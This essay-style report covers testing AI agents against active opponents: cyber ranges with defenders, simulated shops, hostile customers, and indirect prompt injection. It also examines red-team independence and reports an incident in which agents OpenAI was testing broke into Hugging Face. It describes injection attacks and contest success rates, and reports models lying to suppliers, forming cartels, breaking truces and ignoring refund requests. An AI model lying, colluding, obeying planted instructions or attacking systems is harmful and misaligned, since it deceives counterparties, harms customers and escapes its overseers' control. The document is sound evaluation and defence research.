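*Synthetic APTs* also changes the headline result of *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* from a reduction *to* between 0 and 55 per cent to a reduction *by* between 0 and 55 per cent. Neither version describes all 20 of the earlier results.

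### Lessons from commercial security software

The defenders in these studies used open-source tools, which mostly follow their operators' instructions. Many companies instead buy products that decide automatically when to block an account or isolate a machine. *Closing the Sim-to-Real Gap* (Prinos and Brush, 2026) tested AI defence agents on an eight-machine network that ran one of these products, Microsoft Defender XDR. Prinos and Brush work for Horizon3.ai, and the attacker was the company's automated hacking product, NodeZero. A defence agent chose security settings, NodeZero attacked, and the agent saw the results before choosing again.

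Early trials produced almost no data about the defence agent because alerts from previous attacks had built up until the security software rated the machines as high-risk. The software then locked accounts, isolated machines and stopped NodeZero's actions. The researchers had to clear the old alerts after every experiment and release some accounts by hand.

Each attack had changed the conditions for the next, so the trials were not independent, even though the researchers had reset the machines. Clearing the alerts fixes this, but it also removes a real advantage for defenders, since a company that has just suffered four attacks will probably be more watchful for a fifth. To measure that advantage, an evaluator would have to keep the history and treat the whole series of attacks as one trial.

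Prinos and Brush also found it hard to tell whether the defence agent deserved credit for a blocked attack. Its settings might have stopped the attack, or the software might have acted on its own, and the software's behaviour changed during the evaluation. The product's records were of limited help because Microsoft designed them for security analysts who investigate incidents, not for researchers who need to trace each block to its cause. If researchers can't identify the cause, an evaluation could rank one defence agent above another because the software happened to be more aggressive when that agent was tested.

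Real security teams also have to find attacks among many false alarms. Prinos and Brush cite a four-year study in which analysts received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day, of which 0.01 per cent, or about 2 to 13, came from real attacks. In the military run that Opus 4.6 defended successfully, the monitoring system produced 4,157 alerts in 32 minutes, mostly because the attacker was scanning the network. A range with ordinary users at work would be a harder test of detection.

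### RAND's case for active defenders

Much of the pressure to add defenders comes from how quickly agents have outgrown the older tests. RAND, an American research organisation, had earlier given people eight hours to work on a set of hacking challenges with the AI chatbots of August 2025. They almost never solved the harder ones. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Code, a tool that lets Claude models act on a computer, solved each of the same challenges in under an hour with very little human help. The whole set cost less than $20.

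Sperisen and colleagues expect that every good model will eventually pass tests on cyber ranges of passive machines, so these tests will no longer distinguish between them. They conclude that evaluations should include active defenders who can detect and counter an attack. They also point out that tests of attack alone leave out any help AI gives defenders.

Evaluators could instead keep building harder networks, but judging by Zero Energy, this is a slow way to stay ahead. AISI spent five months on it, and the agents solved it the first time AISI used it (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). The range did separate the Astra models from GPT-5.6 Sol, but it can't show whether the next model is better than GPT-6.2 Astra at anything except speed and cost.

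Sperisen and colleagues warn that tests with active defenders are more complex and expensive, and that the results depend on the defenders' skill. For example, on the company network in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, the same attacker took 6 machines from one defender and 11 from another. An attack success rate therefore means little unless the evaluator also says who was defending, what they could see and how long they had.

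Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues see an advantage in using AI for both sides: as models improve, the defender improves along with the attacker, so the test never becomes too easy. But the score then measures the gap between the two. If both improved at the same rate, the score would stay level while the danger grew for any company still using last year's defences. Evaluators can address this by also running each new attacker against an unchanged, older defender.

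Real defenders also probably will not use AI as freely as the defenders in these ranges. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that Dave Chismon of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre argued in September 2026 that they cannot yet do so, and that automated defences would struggle to keep pace. The defenders on the 30-machine network got their perfect scores by cutting off every server on suspicion, which few companies would let an AI do.

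### Whether an undefended range is a prudent upper bound

One could argue that leaving defenders out is safer. If a defender can only make an attack harder, an undefended range shows the most an agent could achieve, and anyone who prepares for that will be prepared for anything less. As with other fixed tests, this reasoning works best when the agent fails, since a defender is unlikely to have helped it succeed.

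Even a failure is reassuring only if the agent performed at its best. AISI noted that GPT-5.6 Sol might have solved Zero Energy with more time, more computing power or different instructions. It similarly describes the Astra results as "a floor, not a ceiling" because better software around the model or a human guide could improve them. The same range can therefore understate an agent's abilities and overstate how far it would get on a defended network, and evaluators cannot assume that these two errors cancel out.

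The range must also contain the openings that a real network has. In one of the military runs, the attacker sent 21 deceptive emails, but the network had no users to open them. Zero Energy also had no users, and it lacked the cloud services that most organisations now rely on.

When an agent succeeds every time on an undefended range, the upper bound on its success rate against defenders is 100 per cent, so the test does not narrow the estimate. An undefended range is still a sensible test for a developer or government deciding whether to restrict a model. Many real networks are poorly guarded, so a model that can break into a hardened but unwatched network is dangerous even if the best security teams could stop it. AISI says that its results support OpenAI's decision to rate both Astra models "Critical", OpenAI's highest level of cyber risk.

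Someone defending a network also needs to know how long an attack takes. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra both have perfect scores on Zero Energy, but the median successful run took 42.6 hours for GPT-6 Astra and 15.4 hours for GPT-6.2 Astra. Suppose a company takes D hours on average to find and remove intruders, and is equally likely to do so in each hour they remain. An attack that needs t hours then finishes before the intruders are removed with probability e^(−t/D). The table applies this formula to the two median times, with invented values for D.

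| Average time to remove an intruder | GPT-6 Astra finishes | GPT-6.2 Astra finishes |
|---|---|---|
| Never removed | 100% | 100% |
| One week | 78% | 91% |
| 24 hours | 17% | 53% |
| 8 hours | 0.5% | 15% |

Two agents that look identical when tested without a defender differ threefold against a company that takes a day to respond. The company can also see how much a faster response would help, which a test without a defender would not show. The calculation is crude because an attacker trying to avoid notice would probably work more slowly, and a noisy one would be easier to find.

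Cost matters because an attacker can try again. The median successful run cost $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. At the 24-hour company, GPT-6.2 Astra would need about two attempts on average and GPT-6 Astra about six, if every attempt had the same chance of success. Neither cost would deter a serious criminal. But the chance of success should fall if the defenders close the route after each attempt, and only a test that lets them do so can measure by how much.

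Some evidence suggests that AI models can get better at attacking without getting similarly better at hiding. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluation, compares the model with GPT-5.6 Sol on separate tasks. Astra averaged 100 per cent in simulated network attacks, up from Sol's 94 per cent, and 100 per cent in finding and exploiting software flaws, up from 85 per cent. In evasion, the average rose only from 51 to 52 per cent. If other models showed the same pattern, tests on undefended ranges would overstate how fast the danger to a well-monitored network is growing. However, this is a single comparison between two models, and Astra still evaded detection in about half of the tests.

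## Agents facing hostile users, traders and attackers

The agents on the cyber ranges were usually the attackers, but an agent that runs a shop, answers customers or reads its owner's email is more likely to be a target. Evaluators have tested such agents with and without opponents. Few of the comparisons below change only the opponent, but some come close.

### One shopkeeper in a simulation, an office and a newsroom

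*Vending-Bench* (Petersson, 2025) had AI agents run a simulated vending machine, ordering stock, setting prices and paying a daily fee. Each task is easy, but doing them all sensibly over a very long run is difficult. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3-mini made a profit in most runs. Every model also had runs that failed, for example because it misread a delivery schedule or forgot an order, even though nobody in the simulation was trying to ruin the business.

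Andon Labs, the company behind the benchmark, then helped Anthropic try the same thing with a real shop. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes how Claude Sonnet 3.7, nicknamed Claudius, sold goods from a small refrigerator and some baskets in the company's San Francisco office for about a month, and lost money. Staff could message Claudius, and they immediately tried to make it misbehave. It refused requests for harmful instructions, but staff talked it into giving them many discount codes and several free items, including a tungsten cube.

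Hostile customers do not explain all of the loss. One person offered Claudius $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, and Claudius only said it would keep the request in mind. For a time it also told customers to pay into an account that did not exist. It could have made both mistakes with polite customers. Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, in which AIs start real businesses, lists one business with four sales and a loss of $177 and another with no sales and a loss of $95. An AI can evidently lose money in the real world just because few people buy from it. The simulation and the office also differed in the model, the goods and the tools, so the gap between their results is poor evidence of the opponents' effect.

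Anthropic's second *Project Vend* report (2025) covers a longer trial with newer models, Claude Sonnet 4 and then 4.5. Claudius could now see what it had paid for each item, had to research prices before quoting them, and answered to a second AI agent that acted as chief executive. Loss-making weeks largely disappeared, but staff still found ways to exploit it. One proposed fixing the price of onions in advance, a kind of contract that American law has banned since 1958, and both agents were ready to sign. Another claimed, without evidence, that a whole department had voted for a particular name for the chief executive. Claudius accepted the claim and soon announced that a member of staff had been elected to the job.

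The shop's results improved partly because its customers put less pressure on it. Anthropic mentions that staff had begun to tire of pressing for discounts, and that its internal red-teaming had slowed down after many months. A shop will look more robust when its opponents lose interest, even if the agent running it has learned nothing. The profits therefore reflect both a better agent and weaker opponents, and how much each contributed is unknown.

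Anthropic responded by finding Claudius new opponents in the newsroom of the *Wall Street Journal*. Joanna Stern, who wrote about the trial for the paper, recalls that her colleagues "collectively tried to outsmart" it. Within days, Claudius gave away nearly all its stock, including a PlayStation 5 that staff had persuaded it to buy for marketing, according to a passage of her article quoted in NextDraft's *Bottom of the News*. FlowingData's *AI vending machine gets tested* (2025) reports that the paper's director of data journalism accused Claudius of breaking a company rule he had made up and told it to stop charging. Claudius then cut every price to zero. It ran for three weeks and went bankrupt, according to Stern's article as reproduced in the AI Incident Database.

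The newsroom tried the set-ups from both phases, so the opponents differ more than the agent does in this comparison. The comparison is still loose, because the reporters had different goods to ask for and were going to write a story that would be better if the shop went bankrupt. The trial is strong evidence that determined customers could empty this shop, but we can infer little from it about an ordinary office, where perhaps two or three people would try.

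### Rival sellers

Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* gives an agent $500 and scores its bank balance after a simulated year. Some suppliers overcharge or try bait-and-switch tactics, and unhappy customers demand refunds, but no other seller competes for the agent's customers. Most of the shop benchmarks that *AutoVend* (2026) surveys also have only one seller.

Vending-Bench Arena puts several agents' vending machines at one location. The agents may trade and make deals with each other, but Andon Labs scores each on its own balance. In September 2026, it tested three new models in six solo runs each and four games among the three. *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports the balances.

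| Model | Average balance alone | Average balance against the other two | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | $10,530 | −27% |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | $7,930 | −25% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | $8,094 | −12% |

This is the best-matched pair of results for shops, because the models and nearly all of the simulation stayed the same. But adding a rival has two effects. The rival can respond to the agent's prices, and its machine would take some customers even if its own prices never changed. Andon Labs could separate these effects by running each agent beside a machine with a fixed stock and price list. The fall of $1,141 for Opus 5.5 may also be chance, because most of the leading models on the solo leaderboard have error ranges of $1,000 to $2,000.

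The rivals are also far from a worst case. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* cites Andon Labs' estimate that a strong human strategy would make roughly $63,000 in the solo version, more than four times what GPT-6 Sol made. An agent that has faced only rivals at this level has not been tested against a good trader. And each rival is trying to make money for itself rather than to ruin its competitors.

Competition may also change which model comes out ahead. Claude Opus 5 averaged $11,182 alone and GPT-5.6 Sol $9,619, but GPT-5.6 Sol won when they met in the Arena, as TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports. The solo error ranges overlap, so the reversal could be luck. (TechRepublic also describes the $11,182 as the result of competition, although the leaderboard gives it for the solo version. It is an easy slip to make, and it turns an unopposed score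 into an opposed one.)

The Arena is most clearly useful as evidence of how agents treat competitors, since an agent on its own has nobody to fix prices with. Opus 5 proposed or joined a price cartel in all six of its Arena games, and it broke 11 truces, compared with two for GPT-5.6 Sol and one for a third model, Kimi K3. TechFeed, a Japanese news aggregator, adds that Opus 5 dropped an agreement with Kimi K3 and did not tell Kimi K3 for a week, while both competitors undercut it. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* describes an earlier set of games in which Claude Fable 5 was the only one of three models to start a price-fixing scheme. In the September tests, Opus 5.5 considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it every time.

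Some of the other parties in the Arena have too little power to test an agent much. Opus 5 paid customers $8.54 in refunds over six games, while GPT-5.6 Sol paid $655. In one run, Opus 5 reasoned that ignoring refund emails would save money and carried no clear penalty. Agents could complain to the management, but every complaint received the same automatic reply and had no other effect. Real customers can reverse a card payment or complain in public, so ignoring them might work less well outside the simulation.

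### Customers who want what the policy forbids

Tau-bench, which the software company Sierra released in 2024, is a well-known customer service test with no opponent. A language model plays a customer of an airline or an online shop. The agent has a written policy and tools for changing bookings or orders, and a program checks whether the company's database is correct at the end. GPT-4o succeeded on fewer than half of the tasks when the benchmark appeared. When it tried each shop task eight times, it succeeded every time on fewer than a quarter of them. Newer models do much better. The simulated customers can be vague or change their minds, but they have no plan for getting round the rules.

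In 2025 researchers at IBM built tau-break, a hostile version of tau-bench in which customers ask for things the policy forbids, such as a refund on a ticket that does not qualify. The attacking system uses the policy to identify which facts would get the agent to agree, then steers the conversation towards them. It got agents to break the policy more often than general-purpose tricks, such as emotional pleading, that make no use of the policy.

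The difference between the two benchmarks' scores does not measure the effect of hostility, though, because tau-bench counts tasks that the agent completes and tau-break counts rules that it breaks. An agent that refused every request would fail nearly all of tau-bench and get a perfect score on tau-break. A fair comparison would give the agent the same customer record, order and policy twice, and change only the customer's aim. For instance, the customer might return a coat within the time limit in one conversation, and in the other return it ten days late and lie about it. Evaluators would then have to count both the money wrongly paid out and the honest claims wrongly refused.

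Bousetouane (2026), in *ProofAgent Harness*, describes a more general tool for such tests, covering customer support, medical triage, privacy and programming. It puts an agent through a long hostile conversation, then has several AI "jurors" score the transcript and identify the exact turns where the agent went wrong. Strong agents tended to fail at particular turns, or when someone recast a forbidden request as something else, rather than across the whole test. Bousetouane works for the company that makes the tool, so others need to check whether this is generally true. If it is, an average score over many conversations is a poor summary of an agent's performance, as it was for the refund agent whose weakness was empty parcels.

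### Agents that bargain with agents

When an AI agent buys on somebody's behalf, the seller may be an AI agent too. Microsoft's Magentic Marketplace, released in November 2025, simulates such a market, with some agents buying for customers and others selling for businesses such as restaurants. The researchers first ran it with honest sellers, then let some sellers manipulate the buyers with tactics ranging from made-up awards to instructions hidden in their messages. GPT-4o and two small open models sent all their payments to the manipulators under the strongest tactics, while Claude Sonnet 4 resisted every tactic.

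These two conditions are nearly comparable, because the customers and goods were the same and only the sellers' behaviour changed. However, the sellers used a set list of tactics, so Sonnet 4 achieved its clean record against scripted opponents. All of these models are now old.

Even in the honest market, buying agents tended to accept the first offer they received, which made a quick reply worth 10 to 30 times as much as a better product. Customers lose a little from this when sellers are honest, since the first offer will often be reasonable. The weakness matters more when sellers are dishonest, because a dishonest seller who knew about it would reply first every time.

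A stronger counterpart can do damage without cheating. In Project Deal, an Anthropic experiment from 2026, Claude agents bought and sold employees' belongings for them. Employees with the stronger model got better prices on average, and those with the weaker one did not seem to notice their disadvantage. A company that tested its buying agent only against sellers of equal ability would also miss any disadvantage against stronger ones.

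Recent Vending-Bench runs include cases where the tested agent was the dishonest party. In one solo run, Opus 5.5 was paying its supplier $1.35 for a can of soda and asked for a price of $1.00, which the supplier refused. It then told a competing supplier that it currently paid $1.00, and the competitor matched that price. GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 also lied to suppliers. Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the model had the true figure in front of it or its reasoning shows that it invented the number, so honest confusion doesn't count.

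So part of an agent's profit in the solo version depends on how gullible the simulated suppliers are. A wholesaler who asked to see an invoice, or remembered what the agent claimed last month, would make lying less profitable and might refuse to deal again. The benchmark can therefore overstate how well a dishonest agent would do in business, just as a test on an undefended network overstates how far a hacking agent would get.

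### Instructions planted in what an agent reads

An attacker can hijack an agent without ever talking to it directly. Language models receive their owner's instructions and the material they work on as one stream of text, and they do not reliably tell the two apart. *Governing Execution Risk in Agentic AI Systems* (Zhu and Yang, 2026) gives the example of an employee who asks an assistant to summarise some emails, one of which contains an attacker's instruction to forward future mail elsewhere. If the assistant follows that instruction, the attacker has hijacked it. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection. It has affected real products, including Microsoft 365 Copilot, where a crafted email could cause the assistant to leak confidential company information.

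Researchers often measure the danger with AgentDojo, a simulated office with tasks in banking, workplace chat, travel and general administration. Each test gives the agent an ordinary task, plants hostile text somewhere the agent will read it, and checks whether the agent does what the attacker wants. AgentDojo came with a standard set of attacks, so a developer who reports resistance to them has tested the agent against a fixed opponent.

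In January 2025 the US AI Safety Institute, since renamed, and British colleagues tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet on AgentDojo. The best existing attack succeeded 11 per cent of the time. The red team then wrote new attacks for this agent, and the best of those succeeded 81 per cent of the time. The agent and the simulated office were the same in both tests, so this comparison isolates the effect of an adaptive opponent better than any of the comparisons from shops or customer service. The 11 per cent figure was correct for the old attacks but underestimated how often a capable attacker would succeed by a factor of about seven.

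Zhu and Yang found a smaller gap. On AgentDojo's workplace-chat tasks, their method succeeded 77.1 per cent of the time, compared with 58.3 per cent for the best existing automatic method, because it learned from how far each failed attempt had got. The baseline was already an automatic attacker rather than a fixed list, which left less room for improvement. An adaptive opponent will always appear to add less when the fixed attacks are better.

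They also warn that a weak agent can look secure because it isn't capable enough to carry out the attacker's orders. Such an agent would become less safe as it got better at its job, even if it were no easier to fool. A hijacking rate therefore means little without the agent's success rate on legitimate tasks.

Defences have the same problem as the repaired Go programs. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere examined twelve published defences. Most of the inventors had reported attack success rates near zero. The researchers designed attacks for each defence, and against most of them these attacks succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time. They also ran a contest with over 500 participants, in which human attackers beat every defence they faced.

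The defence that Zhu and Yang propose has not yet faced its main test, an attack method that it did not learn from. It learned from hijackings produced by their own attack method, and it steps in when an agent's behaviour resembles them. It cut that same method's success rate to zero without making the agent worse at legitimate work.

Nasr and colleagues measured something close to a best response, with far more time, feedback and computing power than an ordinary criminal has. Public contests show what a large crowd can do with less help. In spring 2025 the security company Gray Swan ran a contest in which nearly 2,000 people made 1.8 million attempts to get 22 AI agents to break their rules. More than 60,000 succeeded, or about one in thirty. Most agents broke a given rule within 10 to 100 attempts.

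A later contest, whose results were published in March 2026, tested only attacks that used planted text, and attackers also had to keep the agent from telling its user what had happened. The 464 participants made 272,000 attempts on 13 models. Their success rate ranged from 0.5 per cent against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent against Gemini 2.5 Pro. The two contests had different rules, so the lower rates in the second do not prove that agents had become safer.

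### Why the number of attempts matters

An attack that works only a few per cent of the time can still be a substantial risk if the attacker can try repeatedly. If each attempt works with probability p and attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts works is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For an attack that works 5 per cent of the time, ten attempts give 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 per cent. At 0.5 per cent, the best rate in the 2026 contest, a hundred attempts give about 39 per cent.

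The assumption of independence is often wrong. Suppose an agent falls for an attack every time on one task in twenty, and never on the other nineteen. Its average rate is also 5 per cent, but an attacker who repeats the attack ten times on one randomly chosen task still has only a 5 per cent chance of success, while one who tries it on ten different tasks has a chance of about 40 per cent or slightly more. The risk from repeated attempts therefore depends on whether the attacker can vary the target or the attack.

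Anthropic's November 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4.5, the report on testing issued with the model, gives the share of planted-text attacks that succeeded within one, ten and a hundred attempts. These measurements can be compared with the formula.

| Attempts allowed | Measured success | Success if attempts were independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| 100 | 63.0% | 99% |

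The formula is nearly right for ten attempts but greatly overestimates the success rate for a hundred. Some targets evidently resisted everything the attackers tried. Similarly, when the US government test repeated each attack 25 times, the average success rate rose from 57 to 80 per cent, whereas the formula would have predicted almost 100. These are old models, and newer ones may well resist better. Evaluators therefore need to measure success at the number of attempts a real attacker could make, because neither the single-attempt rate nor the formula gives that figure.

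The number of attempts an attacker gets depends on the setting. A refund agent can limit how many claims it accepts from one account, and a person who tells it three different stories should arouse suspicion. Someone who plants text on a public web page faces no such limit. Every agent that reads the page is another attempt, and the attacker loses nothing when an attempt fails.

### What the unopposed tests missed

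- **Generosity to people who do not deserve it.** Claudius made money from customers who acted in good faith, and lost nearly all its stock to a newsroom within days.
- **The next trick.** When Anthropic's staff tired of asking for discounts, they moved on to invented votes and an illegal onion contract.
- **Conduct towards competitors.** Opus 5 could not form a cartel or break a truce until it had rivals, and then it joined or proposed a cartel in every game.
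- **The price of a harmless-looking habit.** Taking the first offer costs little among honest sellers, but it would let a dishonest one win by replying fastest.
- **Attacks that nobody had written yet.** Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave way to 11 per cent of the best standard attack's attempts and 81 per cent of the best new one's.
- **Persistence.** Attackers beat Opus 4.5 in 4.7 per cent of cases with one attempt and in 63 per cent with a hundred.

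## What makes a red team independent

A company that decides to test its refund agent against dishonest customers has to choose who will play them. Its own staff know the system well, but the manager who wants to release the agent may also decide their promotions. Outsiders have no such manager, though they may need the company's permission to publish or hope for another contract. Independence has several parts, and a team can have some without the others:

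- Who chooses the team's members and pays them?
- What may the team know about the system?
- Who chooses the attacks?
- Who can stop a test or change its rules?
- Who receives the findings?
- May the team publish them?

Van Riper, for example, chose Red's moves at Millennium Challenge until the exercise director gave Red's staff different orders through a subordinate. Even a team that is free in all six respects may change nothing if nobody has to act on its findings.

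### The airport red team

After a bomb destroyed Pan Am Flight 103 in 1988, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a red team to test airport security covertly. From 1990, its four to eight members tried to get fake bombs and weapons past the airlines' screeners. Bogdan Dzakovic, who joined in 1995, later alleged that FAA officials had suppressed the team's findings to protect the airlines. The U.S. Office of Special Counsel (2003), which handles complaints from federal whistleblowers, described the resulting investigation in a letter to the president.

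The red team chose its attacks more freely than the FAA's local inspectors did. Because their tests could lead to penalties, the inspectors tried to be fair to the airlines and put the fake bomb in an uncluttered bag where an X-ray operator could easily see it. The red team hid its devices among other belongings, as a terrorist might. At Frankfurt in 1996, screeners missed the first 13 devices. The team paused for a few months to let the American airlines improve, and the screeners then missed another 18. Dzakovic writes in *The Paul Revere Forum* that the team tested American airports in 1998 and, at most of them, got guns and bombs through checkpoints at least 85 per cent of the time.

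The Department of Transportation's inspector general confirmed that the red team had reported high failure rates throughout its existence, and that improvements in screening had not lasted. FAA headquarters sometimes fined airlines or sent them letters, but it did not track whether anyone fixed the problems. It also did not routinely share the letters with the red team or the local offices that were supposed to follow up. The red team's job did not include going back to check repairs. CSET notes more generally that red-teaming only measures security, so somebody else has to improve it.

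The team's own manager could also change its rules. In August 1999 he told members by email to contact local FAA officials before testing a particular type of bomb-detection machine, although the team's founding document, which he had written, required surprise. He explained that the team kept arriving to find machines broken or without a trained operator, and the inspector general thought this plausible. The failure rate rose slightly after the change, so there is little sign that the warnings made the screeners look better, though some members had not followed the instruction.

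The inspector general found gross mismanagement but did not substantiate deliberate suppression, and Dzakovic disputed that conclusion. The Office of Special Counsel observed that aviation security suffered either way. The difference still matters to anyone designing a red team, because independence can protect findings from suppression without protecting them from neglect. To prevent neglect, a named person must respond to each finding by a set date, and the team must be allowed to return and check.

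The Transportation Security Administration, which took over airport security after the attacks of September 2001, set up a system to track recommendations. It also kept every former member of the red team out of its new covert testing unit, even though the investigation had blamed their managers. This exclusion probably discouraged future testers.

### Team B

Unlike the airport team, Team B had influence. In 1976 the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a panel of outside advisers, believed that American intelligence was underestimating Soviet nuclear forces. George Bush, then the director of central intelligence, agreed to let outsiders reassess the evidence. Three groups, together called Team B, studied the same data as the government's analysts. Two examined technical questions, and the third examined Soviet goals.

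Team B was independent of the analysts it was checking, but not of its sponsor, which had an opinion. Members of the advisory board helped choose the participants. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode* (1978) concluded that the outcome for the group on Soviet objectives was "predetermined" because its members represented only one segment of opinion. The intelligence agencies made matters worse by sending fairly junior specialists to debate prestigious outsiders.

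The committee chose not to judge who was right about the Soviet Union. Later evidence suggests that Team B overstated the threat in important respects. For instance, it thought the Soviet Union might build 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, but the historian Anne Hessing Cahn later put the number at 235. Podvig's *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (2008) disputes the claim that Moscow's missile programme showed it was seeking the ability to disarm the United States in a first strike.

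Team B still has defenders. The National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archives* (2025) credits it with exposing bad habits among CIA analysts, such as assuming that Soviet leaders thought as Americans did. The encyclopedia article *Team B* quotes one verdict that virtually all of the team's criticisms "proved to be wrong" and another that the team was right on every key issue.

The two technical groups did better. The Senate committee found that they had real give-and-take with the government's analysts and clearly contributed something useful. One likely reason is that data can help settle a dispute about a missile's accuracy, whereas almost any evidence can be made to fit a theory about Soviet intentions.

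A red team can therefore be prejudiced, provided that something outside the team decides whether an attack has worked. A tester who despises the airline still has to get the bag past the X-ray machine, and one who despises the shop still has to get money out of its agent. Testers' opinions matter more when they also report how likely a failure is, how serious it would be or why the agent behaved as it did. For those judgements, a sponsor should choose people who disagree with one another, much as the Senate committee recommended for later outside panels.

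### The Pentagon's test office

Congress created the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) in 1983 to oversee tests of whether new weapons work in combat conditions. The office has much stronger legal protection than the FAA's red team had. The Senate confirms its director, who reports to both Congress and the secretary of defense, and the law requires an unclassified version of its reports.

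On 27 May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon's testing office to cut most of its staff, leaving 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader. *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (Defense News, 2025) quotes his stated reason, that "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" were slowing the delivery of weapons. *Behemoth Golden Dome may face lackluster scrutiny in Trump's Pentagon* (Albon, 2025) cites unnamed sources who said the order was at least partly prompted by the office's plans to oversee testing of Golden Dome, a proposed missile defence system.

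GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) reports that the test oversight office had 89 authorised civilian posts in May 2025, 30 in June and 45 by January 2026. Senator Warren's office (2026) gives the starting figure as 126. The number of weapons programmes under the test office's oversight fell from 265 in 2024 to 173 in 2025. GAO found that the reorganisation had streamlined some processes but reduced the office's capacity for oversight. Staff said they had taken on more programmes, some in fields they did not know, and that weapons were now more likely to reach troops with undocumented faults. They also lost access to test data for about two months because the reorganisation had stopped the work of the contractor that held it.

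The tested side may also be able to avoid the test. Staff told GAO they were concerned that the armed services could develop weapons through a faster process to escape some testing requirements. In February 2026, only 15 of the roughly 110 programmes in that process were on the office's list.

Congress responded in its defence act for 2026 by requiring the Pentagon to request enough money for the director to do the job. An official performing the director's duties signed DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) in March 2026. But by 31 July all the unclassified annual reports had disappeared from the office's website, and in August Senator Elizabeth Warren and other members of Congress asked Hegseth to restore them and reverse the cuts. At the end of that month, Terrill (2026) reported in *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* that the Pentagon says the cuts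 will save money.

The office still has its legal mandate, but the department whose weapons it tests controls its staffing, workspace and website, and has considerable influence over its budget.

### Two sets of advice

The Defense Science Board's *The Role and Status of DoD Red Teaming Activities* (2003) describes how red teams usually fail. Some lose their independence, occasionally by trying to guess what the sponsor wants to hear. Others have so little contact with decision-makers, or with the people they are testing, that everybody ignores them. The board recommends "independence with accountability", support from senior leaders, and a process that requires somebody to consider the findings in time to act. It adds that the organisations most in need of a red team often have a culture hostile to one.

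Micah Zenko's *Red Team* (2015) reaches similar conclusions and offers six rules. The boss must want the red team. The team should stand outside the organisation's hierarchy but understand how the organisation works. Its members should be fearless sceptics with some tact. They should also vary their methods. Leaders must be willing to hear bad news and act on it, which the FAA failed to do for a decade. They should use red teams often enough to be useful, but not so often that they disrupt other work. Both sets of advice come from experience and case studies, so they show what competent people think works but don't measure how much each rule contributes.

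The Defense Science Board also lists leaking findings to outsiders as a way for a red team to fail, because leaders stop trusting a team that leaks. That makes sense when the leader who commissions the team also bears the risk. But an AI developer's customers bear some of the risk from its agents, and they cannot ask for a fix to a problem they don't know about. The case for publishing findings is therefore stronger for AI than for a general's private war plan, though a team may reasonably wait until the developer has fixed the problem.

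### Who tests AI agents

Five kinds of team now test AI agents from inside or outside the companies that build them. Terms vary, but the table shows the usual pattern.

| Testers | Chosen and paid by | What they may know | Usual weak point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company red team | The developer | Nearly everything | Managers decide what to test and what to publish |
| Contractor | The developer | Whatever the contract allows | Wants the next contract |
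| Government institute | The state | Mostly what the developer agrees to share | Can lose access or funding |
| Public contest | The organisers and sponsors | Usually little more than a user sees | Organisers choose the targets and define success |
| Invited investigators | Often their own funders | What the developer shows them | The developer sets the scope |

CSET notes that companies have understandable reasons, including security, to keep the details of their red-teaming private, and are not required to disclose them. Readers told that a company "red-teamed" its agent therefore often cannot tell who did it, for how long or with what instructions. What a red team looks for also depends on the organization's purpose. A commercial developer may look mainly for faults that would spoil a product, while a national security agency looks for harm on a much larger scale.

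A contractor's independence depends on details that rarely appear in its report, such as whether the developer can veto publication and whether the fee is the same when the findings are unfavorable. Contractors with many clients risk less by displeasing one of them.

The UK's AI Security Institute depends on developers for access to their models, preferably before release, though not for money. For a test like the one on Zero Energy, it also needs versions without the usual safeguards. A developer that disliked the results could become slower to help, unless the law required it to cooperate.

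In contests such as Gray Swan's, hundreds of strangers choose their own attacks and have no reason to please the developer, but they can target only the agents and forbidden actions that the organisers have selected. Prizes also influence what they look for. If the organisers pay for each successful attack, contestants will earn more by repeating an easy trick than by spending a month on a difficult one.

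### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. OpenAI asked two outside organisations to examine what had happened (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). They were METR, which evaluates advanced AI, and Redwood Research, which does research on AI safety. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) sets out the terms of the investigation in unusual detail.

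| | Terms |
|---|---|
| Payment | No fee, but free use of OpenAI's models worth about $400,000 |
| Time on site | Six days over three visits, 29–31 July, 5–6 August and 15–16 August |
| Dates in scope | 26 June to 13 July, as defined by OpenAI |
| Questions | Seven agreed questions, one of them added at OpenAI's request |
| Evidence | About 1,300 transcripts, 1.2 million message-board entries and conversations with nine researchers |
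| Publication | Free to describe the scope and terms in outline; OpenAI could redact anything else that was not public |

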